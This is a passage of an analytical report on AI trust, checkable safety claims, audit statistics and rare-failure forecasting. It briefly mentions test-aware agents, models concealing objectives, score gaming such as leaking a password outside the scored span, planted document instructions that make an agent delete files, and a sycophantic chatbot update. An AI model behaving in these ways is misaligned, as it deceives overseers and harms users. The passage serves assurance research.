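Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. She will often be right, since companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces. But she would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails. The same would be true of a hospital that bought Epic's sepsis model only because so many other hospitals use Epic's records software.

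Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment based on this definition. Researchers would measure how much people trust a system, secretly improve or handicap it, and measure that trust again. The size of the change would indicate how much of the trust was warranted.

Warrant in this sense can still be too weak to act on. Suppose a buyer will trust a system only if it handles ten test prompts correctly. Her trust does depend on the system, since one that fails half the time would almost certainly fail this test. But a system that fails once in 100 uses would pass about 90% of the time. If she needs a failure rate below one in 1,000, a pass is very weak evidence that the system meets that requirement.

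On this account, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a model reasons and finding that it matches what one expects of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, and amounts to trust in the evaluation method. Nobody can yet reliably read a language model's reasoning from its weights, so most trust in such models has to be extrinsic. Extrinsic trust requires test cases that resemble real use, conditions that stay roughly the same after testing, and a measure that captures what the contract promises. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model did not meet the last requirement because of how the company had defined sepsis.

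### Obligations that come from a function

Hawley held that people are trustworthy if they avoid commitments they will not fulfil. Simion and Kelp consider extending this to AI by treating a system's design as its commitments, but they think this gives the wrong results. A cancer detector whose designers left out the most common tumours would count as perfectly trustworthy, since it does what it was designed to do. So would a self-driving car that never accepts a destination.

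Simion and Kelp instead define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that machines have obligations because they have functions. A design function comes from what the designer intended. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped it, which helps explain why hearts still exist. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Cancer detectors still exist because they find tumours, so one that cannot find common tumours fails in its obligations, whatever its designer intended.

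Critics have attacked both the link between function and trustworthiness and the link between function and obligation. J. Adam Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If it does this very well by promoting conspiracy theories, Simion and Kelp's account seems to imply that it is fully trustworthy. They could avoid this by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours. But then a program whose function is to write useful code could not be trustworthy.

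Rune Nyrup also objects to the recommender case. He thinks an AI system's obligations come from the norms that ought to govern its role in a social practice such as medical diagnosis. The problem is that a product's function may serve its owner in ways that harm the people who rely on it. For example, a lender may keep using a credit-scoring program because it predicts defaults well overall, even if it is often wrong about a small minority.

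Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, questions whether functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being to spend her life navigating vehicles, which she must do well to survive. She has no obligation to navigate, and Choi asks why a navigation program would have one. He also argues that trustworthiness cannot be only a matter of obligations. If two devices navigate equally well and only one is obliged to, the one without the obligation seems at least as trustworthy.

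Kelp and Simion reply to Carter and Nyrup that being trustworthy always means being trustworthy to do a particular thing. The recommender is trustworthy to keep people watching, but not to prevent conspiracy theories. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out the murders the boss orders. Moral norms may still give people reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

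They answer Choi's second argument by saying that, on most theories, doing more than duty requires still involves an obligation of some sort. They answer the first by saying that a system ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation device that nobody installs has done nothing wrong. This clarifies what the obligation covers but doesn't explain why the bioengineered navigator has none.

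The reply to Carter works better, but it makes the word "trustworthy" less informative. The GPT-4o update that flattered ChatGPT's users could have been trustworthy for pleasing them but not for giving honest advice. Anyone told that a system is trustworthy therefore has to ask what it is trustworthy for, and whether they need it to do that.

### Reliable methods without insight

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. They were justified because they had good evidence that it worked. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, holds more generally that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain why the process succeeds.

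Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism to apply this idea to computer simulations. Nobody can follow a simulation's billions of arithmetical steps, so scientists need other grounds for relying on its results. They can compare the results with known answers, check that small changes don't greatly alter the results, examine the track record of similar methods and consult experts. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) present computational reliabilism as the main alternative to transparency for establishing that an AI system is reliable.

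A system can be reliable on one set of cases and unreliable on another, which is a difficulty for any reliabilist. Epic's first sepsis model, for instance, did well over the whole hospital stay but little better than chance in the early hours of the stay, before staff had begun to test for infection. The reliabilist can reasonably answer that the relevant cases are those in which people will use the system. But then a good record justifies a belief only about conditions like those the record covers. People who favour transparency hope that understanding the mechanism would also show how the system behaves under other conditions.

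Andrea Ferrario's version of reliabilism focuses on the people who assess a system rather than the system itself. As Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) summarise it in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, a user's confidence in a system is justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. An audit that is as likely to pass bad systems as good ones would not justify confidence, even when its verdict happened to be right.

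Karnatak and colleagues do not consider accuracy enough. A user may accept a correct answer because she has examined the evidence for it or because the system sounds confident, and an accuracy test cannot distinguish these cases. They therefore also require the system to communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and treat users and affected groups as people whose knowledge counts.

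These requirements make sense for a lawyer deciding whether to use a particular paragraph that a chatbot wrote. They are less convincing for relying on a claim about a rate. A clinic can reasonably rely on a trial's estimate of how often IDx-DR misses diabetic eye disease, even if no patient can inspect how the software reached its result.

### Whether trust has to be earned

All the evidence discussed so far takes effort to collect, but people constantly trust one another without collecting any. Most of us, for example, believe what our parents told us about when we were born. Philosophers disagree about what entitles us to do this. Reductivists hold that we always need positive reasons, such as a record of honesty, while anti-reductivists hold that in many situations we may trust by default. *Précis of "Knowledge on Trust"* (Faulkner, 2012) describes an anti-reductivist theory of testimony,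 on which we have a general entitlement to believe what people say.

Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* that we are entitled by default to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires it and we have no defeaters, which here means reasons for doubt. A customer may trust a pharmacist to hand over the right pills without checking her record, because the norms of her profession require her to do so. But if the customer sees her filling bottles without reading the labels, the customer loses that entitlement.

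If functions give machines obligations, as Simion and Kelp believe, this default entitlement to trust could extend to AI. A hospital would be entitled to trust a new cancer detector to find tumours unless it had a reason not to.

A reductivist could reply that trusting pharmacists by default is reasonable only because they usually follow the norm. Training, inspections and the threat of losing a licence help ensure that they do, and knowing about these safeguards is a kind of positive evidence. Norms for AI developers are newer, and there is less evidence that developers follow them. Buyers also often have a reason for doubt, because the company making the claim profits if they believe it.

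Coleman's threshold narrows the disagreement, because even if there is a default entitlement, it does not by itself establish how high p is. The entitlement may be enough for someone who wants an app to translate a menu, where a mistake means ordering the wrong dish. But someone whose loss would be 999 times the gain needs a probability above 0.999, and the existence of a norm is very unlikely to provide that on its own.

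### A system without a track record

The accounts differ most over a system that nobody has used before. On Coleman's approach, a buyer can start from the share of similar claims that turned out to be true. If that share is seven in ten, p starts at about 0.7, which is enough to justify relying on the claim when the loss is up to about 2.3 times the gain. For Baier, Hardin and Ryan, the buyer can place trust only in the developer, and the system itself is something to test.

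On Simion and Kelp's account, a system's obligations depend partly on whether its type has a history. A new cancer detector belongs to an existing type, so it has an etiological function, meaning one that comes from the type's history, and its designer's mistakes count against its trustworthiness. The first system of an entirely new type has no such history, so its obligations can come only from its design. This brings back their original problem, that a badly conceived system could be perfectly trustworthy by its own standard.

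Jacovi and colleagues would let a buyer rely on expert opinion and test sets, but the data that best represents real conditions comes from actual use and does not yet exist. Computational reliabilism is more helpful because a testing method can have a track record even when the system is new. If a set of tests correctly predicted how the last five models would behave after release, that is some reason to believe its prediction about the sixth. The reason is weaker if the sixth works very differently or can detect that it is being tested. Turning such evidence into a value for p is a separate problem.

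### Where blind trust begins

These accounts all treat trust as trust to do something specific. Furlong quotes Hardin's formula that "A trusts B to do X". Jacovi and colleagues' contracts and Kelp and Simion's obligations both specify X, but the claim "This AI is safe" does not. The accounts of when trust is justified also require it to respond to the facts in some way. Reliabilists and reductivists require supporting evidence before trust begins, while Simion and Willard-Kyle require only that trust be withdrawn when there is evidence against it.

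Trusting a system without evidence is blind only if the trust would continue whatever the system did. A diner who tries a new translation app, then deletes it when it mistranslates a menu, trusted it by default but stopped when she had reason to. Even sensible people can trust a system blindly if nobody can notice its failures. For example, when a sepsis alert fails to fire, nothing on the nurse's screen shows the failure.

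A good record can lead people to trust a system blindly. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the argument that you should simply adopt the answers of a system more reliable than you are, because mixing in your own judgement will only make you less accurate. He objects that AI systems make mistakes without the hesitation or incoherence that often reveals a human expert's errors. Users may also wrongly assume that the system has already taken account of everything they know.

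Lange still thinks that people should usually defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but he names four situations in which they should withhold or reconsider their deference:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the system has plausibly not considered.

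A deployer can prepare for these situations before relying on a claim. For the agent that tidies folders, the deployer could decide to suspend the agent if it wrongly deletes two folders in the first 10,000 tasks, and ask someone to compare the folders with the backups every week. If the deployer cannot name any result that would make it stop relying on the claim, or if nobody would see that result, it is already trusting the claim blindly.

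## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment plans. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a language model makes up. The Texas attorney general considered the figures likely inaccurate, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

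An outsider could not have resolved this dispute from the advertised wording, because "<1 per 100,000" does not specify whether the company counted words, sentences or whole summaries, or what made a hallucination severe. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must publish the definition and the method of calculation alongside any such figure, unless an independent auditor's findings support the figure.

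ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-false statement that sets limits on the value of an unambiguously defined property and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. "The agent is safe" doesn't meet this definition, because it leaves "safe" undefined and gives no limits, duration or conditions.

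Suppose a developer sells an agent that works on people's documents, spreadsheets and folders, and claims, "This agent deletes or overwrites a user's files without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary office tasks." That is much easier to check than a claim that the agent is "safe", but an auditor would still need the details below.

| Part of the claim | File-deletion example |
|---|---|
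| Behaviour, and how to recognise it | After the task, a file that existed before is missing or has lost content, and the user's instructions did not allow it. Auditors compare copies of the folders from before and after. |
| System and version | The named model version with the system prompt, tools and permission settings that customers get |
| Range of uses | Writing, editing, filing and spreadsheet tasks, drawn at random from customers' real requests |
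| Maximum rate | Fewer than 1 task in 100,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Validity period | Six months, or until the developer changes any part of the system |
| Result that would count against it | In 300,000 test tasks, seven or more failures refute the claim, and one to six leave it unresolved. Only a run with no failures supports it. |

### Filling in the parts

The hardest word to define in this claim is "permission". If a user asks the agent to clear out old drafts, people may disagree about whether last week's draft was old. The auditor needs a written rule, for instance that a deletion counts as permitted only if two graders, working separately, both read the request as covering that file. The claim counts failures by task, so an agent that deletes 4,000 files in one task has failed once. A buyer who fears mass deletion therefore needs a second claim about the size of the loss.

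The same model can behave differently in different products, so *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) attaches each claim to a "configured system", meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. If an agent asks for confirmation before each deletion during the test but not in the product on sale, a buyer learns little from the test. R-BED is a proposed evaluation method that nobody has yet validated in practice.

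The range of uses can determine whether the claim is true. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a file in one of every million writing tasks but in one of every 10,000 folder-tidying tasks. If 1% of tasks involve tidying, the overall rate is about 1 in 500,000 and the claim holds. If 20% do, the rate is about 1 in 48,000 and the claim is false. A developer could therefore change the result by choosing the mix of tasks, which is why the table specifies a random draw from real requests. A company that wants the agent mainly for tidying should ask for a separate rate for those tasks.

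The maximum failure rate should be based on the loss that users can bear. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks every working day will give it about 5,000 a year. At 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, that person has about a 5% chance of losing a file in a year, and a firm with 200 such people should expect about ten incidents a year. These losses are a nuisance if the firm has good backups, but a firm without them may want a lower limit.

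The confidence level describes how reliably the test rejects an agent whose true failure rate is at or above the limit. At 95% confidence, such an agent has at most a 5% chance of passing. To pass at that level for this claim, an agent must complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

The claim also needs an end date, because the developer will keep changing the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and define which changes would require a new review.

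Finally, the developer and auditor should agree before the test which results would count against the claim. Otherwise the developer can explain away each deleted file afterwards by saying that the task was not "ordinary". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results, publicly or with a credible third party.

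In the example, an agent with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 would fail three times in 300,000 tasks on average. It would fail seven or more times only about 3% of the time, so seven failures are good evidence that the true rate is above the limit. If there are between one and six failures, the claim is unresolved. Srivastava's rules never treat an unresolved claim as safe. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise get a favourable verdict by running too few tests.

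### Two bad drafts

No lost file could refute the claim "Our agent is designed not to delete important files." The developer can reply that the file was not important, that the agent overwrote it rather than deleting it, or that the design was sound and something else went wrong. The claim also does not specify a version of the agent, so the developer can blame an old one.

The flaws in a more technical draft are harder to spot: "In our tests, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the agent's actions deleted a file without permission." The number is the same as in the good version, but it counts actions instead of tasks. If a typical task takes 50 actions, such as opening a folder or reading a page, this draft allows a wrongful deletion in as many as 1 task in 2,000. It also leaves out overwriting. And because it describes only the developer's tests, it could be true even if most of those tests gave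 the agent no reason to touch an existing file.

### Which claims are harder to check

Even a well-worded claim may be impossible to verify by testing. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) separate claims that behavioural tests can support from those that also need "mechanistic" evidence, which comes from inside the model. The table below applies their verdicts to four kinds of claim, roughly in order of difficulty.

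| Kind of claim | Example | Is behavioural evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a capability | The agent can restore a file from a backup | Yes |
| Rate of ordinary failures | The file-deletion claim | Yes, judging by their entry for bounds on bias and robustness |
| Resistance to deliberate misuse | Nobody can trick the agent into deleting files | No separate entry; they consider it often adequate for "specified robustness" |
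| Absence of a hidden property | The agent has no hidden objective and does not deceive | No; mechanistic evidence needed |

One clear success can show that a system can do a task. Showing that it cannot is much harder, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way or too few times. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the best scores came from answers that the model rarely produced. The model could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

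Estimating how often an agent fails in ordinary use may take a great many tests, but an auditor can sample them from the tasks people actually set. Sampling doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't pick prompts at random. An attacker looks for a document whose hidden instructions will make the agent empty a folder, and can then reuse it every day. The best checkable substitute for a failure rate is a claim that specifies the attack, for example that ten skilled testers with 40 hours each failed to make the agent delete a file. A buyer then has to judge whether real attackers will be more capable or more patient than those testers.

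Hidden properties are the hardest to check because a model that conceals an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. Their table lists this as needed, but they concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to solve this problem on their own.

"The agent is safe" usually combines all four kinds, and an auditor should separate them before agreeing to check anything. The file-deletion claim belongs with the ordinary failures only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If the agent is more careful when it detects a test, the auditor must again look for something hidden.

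### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A developer might support the file-deletion claim with a "file safety" score from a test that describes situations to the model and asks whether it would delete the file. That test measures the model's answers, which may differ from what the agent does with a real folder. This is a problem of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as how far a test score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure.

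Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method. The benchmarks were selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, using keywords and a language model. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

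The review mostly records whether researchers argued that their benchmarks were valid, not whether the benchmarks were valid. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, which include many of the tests used to support developers' claims.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity more directly. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, after dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning agreed fairly well with one another. For benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative, so a model that did well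 on one could do badly on another with the same label.

When Desai and colleagues used scoring format and labelled concept to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or grading by another language model) had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. They also found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. For recent commercial releases, developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

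Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between bias benchmarks does not prove that any of them is badly made, because "bias" may cover several separate things. Either way, a good score on one bias test gives a buyer little reason to expect a good score on another. The study covered only tests with a single question and answer, so it provides no direct evidence about tests of agents.

An auditor can run similar checks on the file-deletion test. Deleting some files on purpose would show whether the comparison of folders detects the deletions. If the test measures what it should, more customers should ask for lost files back when they use versions of the agent that do worse on it.

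### When a developer satisfies only the wording

A developer that knows the exact wording of a claim can do the minimum needed to satisfy it. For example, it could make the agent ask for confirmation before every file change. Users would soon click "yes" without reading, and each wrongful deletion would then count as permitted. The developer could also have the agent decline any task that involves existing files. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in chat models, where those that refused more harmful requests in tests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

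Brundage and colleagues also warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. Vague claims don't solve this problem, because a developer that promises only to protect "important" files can evade the promise by choosing which files count as important.

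A better remedy is for the auditor to choose some of the measures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria for success, and want companies to promise not to view or train on the test material without consent. Seth and Sankarapu propose that the auditor control the test set and that an independent body set minimum thresholds, which the developer and auditor could tighten but not loosen. For the file agent, the auditor might record how often it asks for confirmation, how many tasks it completes, and how often users approve a deletion and then restore the file.

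The auditor can keep these measures from the developer and still fix the criteria in advance by giving them to a third party before testing starts. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen their enquiries when they find something unexpected. The auditor should report such findings separately, so that they don't affect the verdict on the original claim.

The auditor's measures can also lack construct validity, so the developer should have a chance to challenge them before the auditor publishes. For instance, the developer might fairly object that some users restore a file because they changed their minds, not because the agent misled them.

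## How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the file-deletion agent completes 10,000 test tasks without wrongly deleting anything. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a test of 10,000 tasks can easily miss a rare failure. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate compatible with such a run at a chosen confidence level.

If the agent fails on each task with probability p, it gets through one task safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

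(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests with no wrongful deletions, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the developer's claimed limit of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, an agent given a million tasks a day would make about 300 wrongful deletions. Supporting the developer's claim takes about 300,000 clean tests at 95% confidence, or about 460,000 at 99%.

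The bound is an upper limit, so the agent's true failure rate may be far lower. It has to be far lower for the developer to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 200,000 tasks comfortably meets the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. At one failure in a million tasks, the chance is 74%. For a 95% chance, the true rate must be about 1 in 5.8 million.

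### When a test fails, or the grader misses a failure

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. The bound is now the failure rate at which the auditor would have a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none, so the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. The table continues the calculation.

| Failures seen | Bound after 10,000 tests | Tests needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
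| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 in 10,000 | 775,000 |

The auditor has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose the plan requires 300,000 tests with no failures, the agent fails once, and the developer asks to continue to 474,000. If the auditor agrees, an agent exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

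A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to good agents. With 775,000 tests and up to three failures allowed, an agent that fails once in a million tasks passes 99% of the time, compared with 74% under the shorter plan. An agent whose failure rate is at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing.

These figures assume that the grader, the person or program that decides whether each task failed, catches every failure. If the grader misses one in five, the auditor sees failures at a rate of 0.8p. A clean run then shows that 0.8p is below 3/n, so the bound on p is 3.75/n. After 10,000 apparently clean tests, the agent could be causing 375 wrongful deletions a day instead of 300, and the claim needs 375,000 tests.

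The auditor can measure the miss rate by planting failures. If the grader catches 80 of 100 planted deletions, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to about 4.2/n. This works only if real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones. A grader that compares lists of file names will catch every deletion but miss every overwritten file, so tests with it can't limit the rate of overwriting, however many the auditor runs.

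A grader that wrongly flags one task in 10,000 will produce about 30 false alarms in 300,000 tests of a perfect agent, so someone has to check each alarm before counting it against the claim. That person should not know which verdict the developer wants.

### Rates too low to demonstrate

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models. For each way that an aircraft system could fail catastrophically, the usual target is a rate below one in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) derives this number from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic types of failure, then each of those 100 types must occur less than once in a billion hours for the expected number of catastrophic failures across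 the fleet to stay below one.

Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours under the zero-failure bound, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* analyses a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten copies running side by side, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies, after 114 years.

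AI developers have one advantage over those testing aircraft, because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If a test task costs $1 to run and grade, 300,000 tests cost $300,000, which is affordable for a product with millions of users. But the cost grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion tasks would take 3 billion tests and cost $3 billion. Rushby puts the practical limit for conventional software at a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Cheap parallel tests may lower that limit by a factor of ten or a hundred, but they do not remove it.

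A long record of safe operation supports only modest predictions. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and used a starting belief meant to represent ignorance. On those assumptions, the probability that the program survives a further time t is

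t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the formula gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 91% chance of another 100 clean hours, a 50% chance of another 1,000, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. The formula also works approximately for tasks. An agent that has completed 10,000 clean tasks has about a 1% chance of completing the next million without a failure.

Developers have tried several ways around this limit. The most natural is to fix each fault as it appears and count the improvement as evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system repaired this way. After the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Later repairs tend to improve reliability less because common faults show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults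 each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. This risk is serious for a language model, because retraining it to stop one kind of deletion changes weights that affect everything else it does. Tests that the old version passed are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

Another approach is to add a second safeguard and multiply the two failure rates. Suppose the agent attempts a wrongful deletion in 1 task out of 10,000, and a second model that reviews its actions misses 1 in 100 of these. If the two fail independently, a wrongful deletion gets through once in a million tasks. But the reviewer may miss exactly the cases that confused the agent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence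 would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence. Multiplying was supposed to make a long test unnecessary, but to confirm that joint failures are rarer than one in a million, the auditor must still watch the agent and reviewer together through 3 million tasks without a joint failure.

Rushby describes a more promising version of this idea, in which a very simple system guards a complex one. A simple program may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs, and mathematical proof can make this more likely. Rushby cites a result that, under suitable conditions, allows an assessor to multiply the failure rate of the complex system by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the model requests a wrongful deletion in 1 task out of 10,000, and the assessor puts the chance that the permission checker has any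 flaw at 1 in 1,000, the combined figure is 1 in 10 million.

That figure depends on the assessor's judgement about the checker. A "perfect" checker must also have the right requirements, and Rushby thinks requirements are where safety-critical systems most often go wrong. For example, a checker can reliably block deletions outside a listed folder but cannot determine whether an instruction to "clear out the old drafts" was meant to include last week's drafts.

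### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor can learn more from a test with no failures if they can measure how close the system came to failing. This is possible with language models because their answers are partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

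Repeating each request 10,000 times also magnifies the effect of grading errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 at random would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps.

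1. For each test query, measure its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator can sample many answers and count, or, for one specific answer, calculate the chance from the model's token probabilities.
2. Rank the queries and keep the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from a few queries of this kind.
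3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow a regular pattern: the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls along a straight line.
4. Fit that line to the ten points and extend it to the size of the deployment. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

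An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow with the number of queries. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single riskiest has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Sampling one answer to each query would almost certainly reveal nothing. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent for the riskiest query from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

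Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. For a forecast of 1%, that means a true value between 0.1% and 10%. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50.

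Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a developer feel safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Someone using the method to decide on a release would still want to add a safety margin to its forecast.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment, which sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term, also gave accurate forecasts. It needed at least 100 samples per query, and sampling an agent that takes 50 actions per task would require much more computation. The forecasts were also for the risk from the worst query, whereas a buyer may care more about the total number of failures. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of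 at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is especially risky.

The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, so they tested the method under a change in scale but not under a change in what people ask. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would break the assumption.

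#### Results on newer models

In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven newer open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting an answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error.

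Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. With only ten points, chance alone tilts the line, usually towards overestimating the risk. The true pattern may also be a curve, in which case extending a straight line gives an answer that is too high or too low, depending on which way the curve bends. The most serious errors come from rare kinds of input that are missing from the test set. Suppose the file agent is dangerous only in folders that two people are editing at once, and one task in 10,000 involves such a folder. A test set of 900 tasks will probably contain none, and the other tasks may provide no information about how the agent behaves there, so a better way of drawing the line would not help.

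Their remedy is to train the model so that its risk scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a maze with traps. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. They also warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password after the part of its answer that the score covers.

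For the first step, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version produces a certain harmful answer once in 10 tries and the original produces it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside auditors lack.

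In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly check partly written answers and concentrate the remaining samples on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. They use the tested model's internal activity as a guide and don't build a second model.

These techniques estimate the risk of a given query very efficiently, but that risk can depend heavily on the query's wording. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore test many wordings of each request rather than only sampling one wording many times.

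### Tasks with several steps

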